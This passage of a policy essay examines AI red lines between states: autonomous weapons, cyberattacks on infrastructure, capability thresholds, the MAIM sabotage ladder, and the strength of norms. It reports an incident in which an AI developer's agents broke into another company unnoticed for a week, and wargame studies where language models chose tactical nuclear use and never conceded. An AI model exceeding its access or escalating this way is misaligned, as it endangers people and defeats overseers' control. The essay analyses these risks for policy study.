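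A strike ordered by a machine without human approval would cross the line under any interpretation. The attacking force's officers would know immediately, but the victim might learn of the machine's role only months later, from an inquiry or a leak, if at all. A limit on major actions is therefore unverifiable. It is also imprecise, so both sides could sincerely believe they were keeping to it while their armed forces behaved quite differently.

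China and the United States may already disagree about past cases. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. American commanders could reply that people had approved those strikes. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, was thinking of such disputes when he called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, both countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

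Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, he thinks, commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials could use such scenarios to make the Shenzhen understanding more precise, by listing the decisions that would determine the outcome of each scenario and agreeing to reserve those for people. Compliance would still be hard to verify, but each government would know what it had promised.

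### A ban on some autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that particular attack. More than 120 countries negotiated over such weapons at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Mother Jones reports. Nearly 100 of them wanted to adopt legally binding rules quickly. Arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and any result required the agreement of every member state. The countries instead gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may be voluntary.

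The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules to be drafted within a year. It wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit their other uses to military objectives. Killing a soldier or civilian with an autonomous weapon would be the clearest violation of the proposed ban.

Witnesses can usually tell whether a weapon has hit someone, often within minutes, but they cannot tell whether a person aimed it. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of their approach. From the ground, a drone steered by software looks much like one steered by a pilot. Investigators who recovered the wreckage might establish within days or weeks that the drone could steer itself, but they would probably need records held by the army that launched it to show that it had done so.

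It is also debatable whether these drones would break the ban, since a person has chosen the target and the software completes the attack. If negotiators allowed this for the last 500 metres, a manufacturer could ask why 600 metres would be worse, and they would have no better answer than Schelling's respondents could have given for a line two miles east of the river.

A narrower ban might cover only weapons that have no means of human control. An inspector could check whether a captured weapon had a radio receiver or a way to call off an attack. This ban would be more precise and easier to verify, but also easier to evade, because a country could install the equipment and never use it.

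Autonomous weapons may spread during the delay. Drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that a UN report counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and semi-autonomous drones carried out some of those strikes. Anna Hehir, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make autonomous weapons. If she is right, by 2028 the conference may be trying to prohibit a common practice, and investigators who prove that a weapon was autonomous may still not know whether a state used it.

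### AI attacks on critical infrastructure

Two of the proposals published in September 2026 would restrict attacks on the systems a country depends on. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, argued that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

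Sisson's limit would allow an attack as long as a person had ordered it. Governments that want to keep the option of attacking an enemy's power grid in wartime might accept this more readily than a complete ban. But the victim would struggle to detect a violation, because a blackout ordered by a general looks the same as one caused by a runaway agent. Even the government that owns the agent may not know the cause at first. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sisson's limit would therefore be most useful as an instruction to a state's own armed forces.

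A ban on the attack itself would be easier to monitor. Customers and engineers notice within minutes that the power has failed, and hospital staff know when they have lost patient records. Investigators may need days to establish that an attacker was responsible, and weeks or longer to identify the attacker. A ban on every cyberattack that shuts down power or hospital care would restrain the use of AI without mentioning it.

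The ban could also apply whether or not anyone had given an order. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) includes both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems acting autonomously. If states accepted responsibility for both, a government could no longer excuse a blackout by claiming that a company's agents had escaped from a test. But every government would then be responsible for accidents at private firms, which the country with the most AI companies might find hard to accept.

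The ban suits some kinds of infrastructure better than others, because some attacks would be less visible. Someone who altered bank records might go unnoticed for months. A military that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would have good reason to keep the discovery secret, because announcing it would reveal a weakness. Other countries could then neither confirm nor condemn the breach. The public would be least likely to learn of an attack on nuclear command, even though that is probably the most dangerous kind.

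The ban would be incomplete in any case. If it covered only damage, states could still break into a power company's network and wait there, ready to cause a blackout later. If it also covered access, it would prohibit much ordinary espionage, which no major power is likely to give up. It would also be odd to apply the ban in wartime, when armies can bomb a power station that their hackers would have to leave alone. A peacetime ban on cyberattacks that disable power or medical care has fewer gaps than the alternatives, although an attacker could still prepare for war while obeying it.

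### Limits on training and capability

Some proposals would restrict what AI systems are able to do. They limit possession of systems with certain abilities rather than use, but they are among the best-known suggestions for AI red lines and have attracted the most detailed criticism.

One approach is for developers to set danger thresholds for their own models, promising that particular safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a certain capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gave the example of a model that would greatly increase the number of people able to produce and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It judged that the best models of 2024 probably could not do this, but that it was hard to know about later ones. If a model did gain this ability, keeping the risk low would be difficult, partly because users find ways around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

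A model crosses such a threshold when it becomes able to do something, and there may be no identifiable moment when this happens. The developer's testers will probably notice first, though maybe only after choosing the right test. Rival governments would depend on what the developer published or what their spies could find out.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a capability limit between states. They suggested that the United States and China each deter the other from "destabilizing" AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks later gave thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. He expected such a project to take months, which would give a rival time to detect and disrupt it.

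The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, assessed this proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It set three conditions for a red line, which resemble Altman's tests. Nobody should be able to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the other side should be able to monitor it, and governments should be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI concluded that a line at automated research would fail.

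AI speeds up research gradually. Each new model can take over slightly more of the work, and no single increase looks large enough to justify sabotage. A rival can therefore advance in small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. There may also be very little time between acceptable activity, such as software that writes other software, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Even months of warning would be of little use if a government spent most of them deciding whether the line had been crossed.

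Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A company that tries to improve a model's programming will probably make it better at AI research too, and the company can add more abilities after training. A foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one, and it would need the inspections to see it.

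MIRI would prefer an earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, so outsiders might know of a violation months before anyone trained a model there. But governments would have to set a limit on the number of chips, and any limit would be arbitrary. They would also forbid many harmless projects to stop a few dangerous ones, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Iran's adversaries faced much the same choice, because enrichment was easier to monitor than work on a weapon but also had peaceful uses.

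The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), addresses the difficulty of observing a crossing by putting the burden of proof on developers. It calls on them to demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. This would help a regulator that can refuse a company permission, but it would help a rival government much less unless that government had some reason to trust the demonstration.

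Inspectors living at a data centre might provide a reason, and could also serve as a tripwire. A state that wanted to start a forbidden training run would first have to deceive them or expel them. Foreign governments would learn of an expulsion at once, even if they never learned exactly what the state did afterwards.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent public campaign for such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for unacceptable risks from AI. They offered examples but left governments to decide what the lines should be.

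The deadline is only weeks away, and governments are far from what the letter requested. The Geneva conference has postponed its decision for two years, and the Shenzhen understanding was an unwritten one between two leaders. Trump also said on the same visit to Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. A general agreement by the deadline is very unlikely.

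Missing the deadline would not prove such an agreement impossible, since fifteen months is a short time for any treaty. The letter's breadth was probably a disadvantage, though. People who disagree about which risks matter most can all sign a request for red lines, but governments cannot keep to a limit until someone has chosen a particular act to prohibit. When the letter appeared, critics complained that it amounted to a call to regulate AI in general.

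More specific wording would not have been enough either. Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, supports red lines only "if they have force behind them". He tells a joke about a reservoir with a sign that forbids drinking below a certain level. Whenever the water gets too low, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". Israel's red lines for Iran shifted in a similar way, even though Israel had military force. The ability to punish a crossing is of limited use if a government keeps deciding that the latest crossing is not worth a war.

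### Fixed red lines or graded responses

Sisson and Jiang's proposals came out of a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have convened since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Sisson and Jiang both want to settle certain limits before a crisis, because an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked.

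Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed think tank in Beijing, argues that no single threshold can stay valid. He proposes that governments respond in graded steps as the risk changes.

Liu's argument is strong when applied to capabilities. A level of performance that looks alarming one year may be ordinary the next. The LessWrong discussion *Smokey This Is Not Nam Or Already Over the Red Line* points out the very large gap between excelling at benchmarks and posing a risk grave enough to justify a red line. Progress within that gap comes from many small improvements, and models are much better at some tasks than at others, so any threshold set there is likely to be too early or too late.

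The history of nuclear diplomacy also gives him some support. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on setting a red line. Lebovic thinks policymakers prefer tangible indicators and pay too little attention to what the other government is trying to achieve. The number of chips in a data centre is also a tangible indicator, and it is weak evidence of whether the owner is planning an attack.

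Liu's objection is much weaker when applied to acts. The line against nuclear use has outlasted great changes in the weapons because it does not depend on how powerful they are. Similarly, a limit on shutting down another country's hospitals would not need revising whenever a company released a better model. Sisson and Jiang's proposals are mostly about acts, so the objection applies less to them than to AI developers' danger thresholds. A more serious problem with the proposals is that several of the acts they name are defined by whether a human gave the order, which outsiders cannot see.

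Graded responses would require governments to agree on how to measure risk, and the United States and China would each have an incentive to rate the other's projects as more dangerous. A system with five grades would also replace one disputed threshold with four. A state could approach each threshold slowly and argue that it had not reached it, and Altman's research suggests that rivals would look for such opportunities.

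Grading does help when the evidence is uncertain. A government that suspects a rival of a forbidden attack but cannot prove it may hesitate to impose a severe punishment, so a rule that offers nothing milder will probably go unenforced. Under a graded system, the government could first ask for an explanation, then restrict the rival's access to sensitive networks, and hold back harsher measures until investigators knew more. The hospital attack would still be forbidden in every case, but the response could depend on the damage and the strength of the evidence.

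Graded measures look like the better choice for the capabilities of AI models, where there is no apparent natural stopping place. Regulators within one country can adjust these measures as they learn more. But between rival countries, even a modest version would require both governments to share test results that they now have strong reasons to keep secret.

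## Placing AI-enabled coercion on an escalation ladder

A government that wants to match its response to the damage must first decide how serious an attack was. Strategists use an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity. A state escalates a conflict when it answers an act with one higher on the ladder. The ladder helps to keep the peace only if both rivals rank the acts in roughly the same order, and they may well rank AI-enabled acts differently.

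### Kahn's ladder

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known escalation ladder in *On Escalation* in 1965. In 1960 he had written as though nuclear escalation would probably be uncontrollable. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the Cuban Missile Crisis then suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages.

Six thresholds divide the ladder's 44 rungs into seven groups. The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965), a review of the book, describes the bottom rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top as "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. The first three rungs cover diplomatic gestures and formal declarations. Above them is the "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold, so called because nuclear rivals hesitate to start even a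 minor crisis that might get out of hand. Rungs 4 to 9 are traditional crises, up to dramatic military confrontations. At the second threshold, above rung 9, people stop regarding nuclear war as unthinkable. The four remaining thresholds are the use of nuclear weapons, attacks on a superpower's homeland, general war between the homelands and the targeting of cities.

Kahn placed some nuclear explosions below his threshold for nuclear use. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", is five rungs below the threshold and covers an accidental explosion or a deliberate one that the attacker tries to pass off as an accident. Kahn evidently thought that an explosion of doubtful intent might not change a war in the way an open attack would. Such doubt should be rare with nuclear weapons, but it may be common with AI agents, as the intrusion into Hugging Face suggests.

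Kahn wanted the ladder to help people examine how crises grow and subside, and he warned against treating it as a rigid template (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). He saw escalation as a form of bargaining in which each side raises the danger to make the other give way. A state is especially likely to keep escalating if it is losing at the current level or believes its survival is at stake, because backing down then looks riskier than continuing.

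Critics have doubted that leaders would behave so deliberately. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the personal essay *What Kahn Got Wrong*, Tow (2026) finds a hidden assumption that the rivals are similar enough to read each other's signals the same way. This second criticism matters more for AI. Even two rational governments could blunder into war if one regarded an act as rung 3 and the other as rung 11.

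### Use of force and armed attack

International law has two thresholds. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an "armed attack" occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and it distinguished them from lesser uses by their scale and effects. The court found that arming and training rebels could be a use of force, but that supplying them with weapons was not an armed attack. On the usual reading, the victim of a lesser use of force may retaliate in other ways but may not use force in return.

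The Tallinn Manual, which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the same test to cyber operations. They count as a use of force if their scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The manual does not bind any state. The lawyers thought that Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force, but only some of them considered it an armed attack. They also disagreed about a cyberattack that crashed a major stock exchange, which would cause huge financial losses without physically harming anyone.

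Governments do not agree on these thresholds either. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, which in practice merges the two thresholds. NATO has declared that a cyberattack on one member can trigger Article 5, its promise of collective defence. But the European Leadership Network, a think tank, found little sign that the allies had seriously discussed how severe such an attack would have to be. The allies may prefer to leave this vague so that an attacker cannot plan to stay just below the limit.

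The test does not depend on how much of an attack AI carries out, but it produces odd results when AI is the target. Malware that burned out a few hundred AI chips would destroy property and might be a use of force. If agents copied a finished model or quietly corrupted one during training, the owner might consider that much worse than losing the chips, but nothing physical would break, and many lawyers would probably say that no force had been used.

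### Ranking acts by their means or their effects

The legal test ranks an attack by its effects, but many people seem to rank attacks at least partly by the means used. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* describes the two theories researchers have proposed. On a means-based view, a cyberattack is less likely to provoke escalation than a bomb because it is a different kind of attack. On an effects-based view, only the damage matters, so a blackout calls for the same response whether a hacker or a missile caused it.

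The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested these views in a survey experiment on the American public, published in 2019. Slides by Schneider (2018) show the design. The survey described an attack on a US power plant in nine versions, which combined three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life and nuclear fallout), and measured support for retaliatory air strikes. Some combinations are strange, such as a cyberattack that spreads fallout, but they separate means from effects, which normally go together. If only effects mattered, a deadly cyberattack should have produced as much support for air strikes as a deadly conventional attack.

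According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, the public was less willing to retaliate for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. The reason is not obvious, since other research has found similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. The Washington Post suggested one in its report on a survey of about 1,000 people. Many respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange, since it depends so heavily on the internet.

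The political scientists Leal and Musgrave found that support for harsher retaliation still rises with the severity of a cyberattack. They saw "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, according to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022). The two findings are compatible if Americans treat cyberattacks as less serious than other attacks but become angrier as the damage grows. An attacker who relied on a milder response would then have no clear warning of when to expect a harsher one.

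The discount also seems to depend on who is attacking. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2026) reports that the public considers even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks by its own side enough to fulfil a leader's threat to use force. A leader could therefore satisfy voters with an operation that the other country barely noticed. This would make a crisis easier to calm if the other country's government saw the operation as minor.

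Hedgecock and Sukin argue that covertness matters more than either means or effects. In their account, support for retaliation depends on how certain the victim is about who attacked it and on when it finds out. This plausibly explains some of the restraint researchers have observed in cyber conflict, and it would apply to many uses of AI. But it implies that an act can move up the ladder after it is over, for example when an investigator names the culprit in the middle of an unrelated crisis.

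These surveys measure what the public would support, mostly in the United States, but a few officials with secret information would make the decision. An American planner who assumes that leaders in Beijing discount cyberattacks as American voters do would be guessing. AI could also change how people rank conventional attacks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that states may go to war more readily if machines do most of the fighting and fewer people die.

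### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes an escalation ladder made specifically for AI. The ladder is part of a proposal for mutual sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state would be in danger if a rival were close to building vastly superior AI, because the rival might either keep control of the system and dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.

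The three think this situation already exists because AI projects are so vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

The ladder starts with spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings. Above the threshold of covert sabotage, a state secretly steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), spoils a training run or makes chips fail more often. Above the threshold of overt sabotage, it openly hacks data centres or the power plants that supply them. Above the kinetic threshold, it physically attacks the same targets. At the top, it attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

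This ladder mostly ranks acts by their means. Hacking a power plant comes below bombing it, even if both cause the same blackout. American voters might agree, judging by the Kreps and Schneider experiment, but a lawyer applying the scale and effects test could put both on the same rung.

As MIRI objected, the project that is supposed to trigger the sabotage is hard to observe. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this by listing defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no tidy technical solution. To make inspections easier to accept, they propose that AI systems carry them out. Such a system could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules, without revealing secrets. They describe this as speculative. It would also require each government to trust inspection software that its rival could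 have tampered with.

Another objection is that the two sides may not agree on what the rungs are. Generous and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, say it is unclear where states' red lines on AI are or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. They also warn that AI-enabled hostility in the gray zone, below the level that would provoke open war, could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the rungs in between. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that governments should clarify the ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals once did. Each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

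This reply conflicts with another part of the plan. The same chapter recommends cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, and says that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover for them. If a developer believes that its run failed because of a bug, its government learns nothing about the attacker's resolve. A state could demonstrate the capability openly, but War on the Rocks notes that cyber capabilities often lose their value once disclosed, because the other side can then fix the weakness. A state could also announce that it was willing to sabotage dangerous projects without saying how. That would make the general threat known, but a rival would still not know whether a particular failure had been a warning.

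MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because a state would be sabotaging a rival's research project rather than retaliating for an attack. A state that bombed a data centre would see itself as responding to a provocation, but under the UN Charter it would probably have used force first, and its rival could claim the right to defend itself. The two governments would then disagree about who had escalated first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, since states might fight to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They still think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing.

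Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be temporary, and they try to keep such a conflict small. They want better cyberweapons, so that nobody has to resort to missiles, and data centres far from cities, so that fewer people die if missiles are used. These measures would reduce deaths if deterrence failed, but they would do less to prevent the failure, which would most likely begin with a disagreement over the purpose of an AI project.

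### How AI models treat thresholds

Governments are starting to use AI models to analyse crises, so how a model ranks the steps on an escalation ladder could affect how leaders see their options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. The ladder had 30 options, adapted from Kahn's, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only descriptions of the options, without numbers, and had to infer which were more severe.

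In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's action with a more severe one, and only that player learned that it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder.

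All three models distinguished going nuclear from other steps, some explicitly in their reasoning, but they did it anyway. Payne concludes that they respected a threshold at total annihilation rather than at first use. They never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when they were losing. Opponents reduced their own level of violence only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18 percent of the time after actual tactical use.

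GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles Kahn's point that a state is more likely to escalate if stopping means defeat. The result also means that a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another.

The game's rules probably explain much of the escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, players were also told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China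 crisis.

A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. Researchers at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to advise a state: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a random order.

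Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

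The gap between 95 percent and 2 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 moves between them. If each move independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear, about 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models, from rules that rewarded escalation, and from each move in a game making the next more dangerous.

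Inconsistency in an AI adviser may be as worrying as aggression. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a recommendation from a different part of the ladder. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

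The benchmark is also limited because its questions are multiple-choice, in English and without follow-up, and it has no expert answers to compare with the models'. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models picked it 19 percent of the time, often to combine several options or attach conditions to one. Neither study included questions about spoiled training runs or hacked data centres. The two studies suggest that a model can recognise a famous threshold without treating it as a limit. There is even less reason to trust a model's judgement where people have not agreed on a threshold.

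### Six moves ranked by attacker and target

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals are at peace, and one is considering six moves against the other. The target would discover each move and learn which country was responsible, but could not be sure of the purpose. The table ranks the moves from 1 (least serious) to 6 (most serious), first as the attacker might see them and then as the target might. The rankings are illustrative, and real governments could order the moves differently.

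| Move | Attacker's rank | Target's rank |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents map the target's nuclear command network | 1 | 6 |
| AI agents copy the weights of the target's best model | 2 | 1 |
| The attacker cuts off the target's access to its AI models | 3 | 4 |
| An AI-run campaign tries to persuade the target's voters | 4 | 3 |
| Malware secretly spoils a training run in the target's data centre | 5 | 2 |
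| An AI-run cyberattack causes a blackout in the target's capital | 6 | 5 |

The six moves form 15 pairs, and the two sides disagree about which move is worse in eight of them. Most of this disagreement comes from the move involving the nuclear command network, which appears in five of those eight pairs. Without that move, the two sides would disagree about only three of the remaining ten pairs.

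The attacker ranks the mapping last because it is ordinary espionage and changes nothing in the network, but the target ranks it by the attacks it might make possible. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that states have reasons to enter these networks both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces in wartime. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a state could mistake such espionage for an attack, and that malware could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. A government that fears losing its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. AI agents could make the misunderstanding more likely because they can explore many systems at once.

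The target might respond by putting its missiles on alert. The attacker's satellites would detect the alert, but its leaders would see no reason for it, because they regard the mapping as routine, if they have even heard of it. They might conclude that the target was preparing to strike, and raise their own alert level. Kahn put this kind of readiness on rung 11. Both governments could reach it while believing that they had only responded to the other.

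The spoiled training run carries the opposite risk. The attacker has deliberately damaged something valuable and may intend this as a serious warning. But nobody is hurt, and the target loses only some money and a few months of work, so it may dismiss the loss. The attacker may then decide the warning was too weak and move on to something the target cannot ignore, such as the blackout. The target would see the blackout as a sudden jump, while the attacker would see it as the next step.

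These rankings would change with the circumstances. A target that believed its survival depended on finishing the model first, as MAIM assumes, would rank the spoiled training run near the top. During a military crisis, it might fear the blackout most, because a blackout could be the start of an invasion.

An attacker that wants to avoid accidental escalation should therefore judge a move by the target's ranking or, if it is unsure, by whichever is higher, the target's ranking or its own. But the target has a reason to exaggerate its ranking. If calling a system vital protected it, a government would soon call many systems vital, and its rival would stop believing it. Claims about nuclear command networks are easier to believe, because both nuclear powers have such networks and each can imagine how it would react to finding an intruder in its own.

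## Judging whether a norm is strong enough to rely on

Even when two rivals agree that an act would be very serious, neither can be sure the other won't do it. A government that wants to rely on a norm, perhaps by spending less on defences against what it forbids, has to judge the norm's strength before a crisis tests it.

In his 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed judging a norm's strength by three properties.

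- Specificity is how precise a norm is. It is high if the people who must follow the norm find it simple and clear, and low if they disagree about what it covers.
- Durability is how long a norm has stood and how well it has survived violation. A norm gains from age, and also from a record of violators paying a price.
- Concordance is how widely states endorse a norm. States that sign a treaty and defend it in public stake their reputations on it, while reservations and special conditions lower the score.

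An observer can score all three from treaties, diplomatic records and past conduct, without knowing whether states will obey the norm next time. If a norm counted as strong only because states later obeyed it, its strength could not explain why they obeyed.

### Submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Legro graded how strong each norm was before the Second World War and compared the grades with what the main European powers and the United States then did.

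He found that the submarine rule was the strongest. A protocol signed in London in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. More than forty states had accepted the rule by 1939, including Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner Athenia without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Its captain had acted against orders, but Germany lifted its restrictions one by one over the following months. In April 1940, Britain allowed its submarines to sink German merchant ships on sight off Scandinavia. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

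The norm against bombing civilians was the weakest. Lawyers drafted rules at The Hague in 1923, but no government ratified them, and nobody could agree on what counted as a military target inside a city. Even so, Britain and Germany avoided deliberately attacking each other's cities for the first months of the war, though Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939. In May 1940, just after Germany bombed Rotterdam, Britain began to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr. By September the two air forces were bombing each other's capitals.

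The norm against gas was of intermediate strength. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it by the Second World War. Japan used gas in China. The powers fighting in Europe all held stocks of it, but none of them used it against the others' forces, even when facing defeat.

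The strongest norm therefore failed first, the weakest held for a while, and the middling one survived. Legro attributes this to organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about how to fight and win. These beliefs influence what the service trains for and buys, how its officers interpret reports of enemy violations, and what they recommend to political leaders.

German submarine commanders saw attacking trade as their main job. The British navy was devoted to battleships, gave submarines a minor role and was less eager to lift the limits on them. Britain's air force had justified its independence by its ability to bomb the enemy's homeland, so it had a bombing plan ready when the war went badly in 1940. The German air force focused more on supporting the army. Most armies disliked gas, which slowed their own troops. When the head of the British army suggested in June 1940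 that Britain might use gas against a German landing, the country had little ready.

Fear of retaliation is the obvious rival explanation and may account for some of this. Germany had less overseas trade than Britain, so it had less to fear from a submarine war. But both countries had cities within reach of enemy bombers, and fear of retaliation did not stop them from bombing each other's cities, though it may have kept them from using gas on soldiers.

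Legro's finding counts against the idea that a precise line produces restraint. Captains and admirals knew exactly what the submarine rule required. Precision makes a violation easier to recognise, but it gives a navy no reason to avoid one. A navy that obeyed the rule would also have given up most of its submarines' usefulness, because a small submarine had no room for a merchant crew and was easy to attack while it waited on the surface.

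The finding is less of a problem for Schelling's argument that states converge on "none" more easily than on "some", because the submarine rule permitted attacks under some conditions, whereas the gas protocol banned gas altogether. Legro's evidence also comes from three norms in a single war, and a historian who knows the outcome may more easily notice the culture that fits it. Legro did not conclude that norms are useless. Germany began the war with limits on its submarines, partly because its leaders worried about how neutral countries would react.

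For AI, the relevant organisations are cyber commands, intelligence agencies, nuclear forces and, to some extent, private companies. A government trying to predict whether a rival will keep a promise would probably learn more from what the rival's cyber command practises than from the promise's wording.

### Rules written before a weapon is in wide use

Several proposed limits on AI cover things no state is known to have done, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear missile. Rules made this early have often been weak on specificity (how clearly they define what is allowed) and concordance (how widely states accept them).

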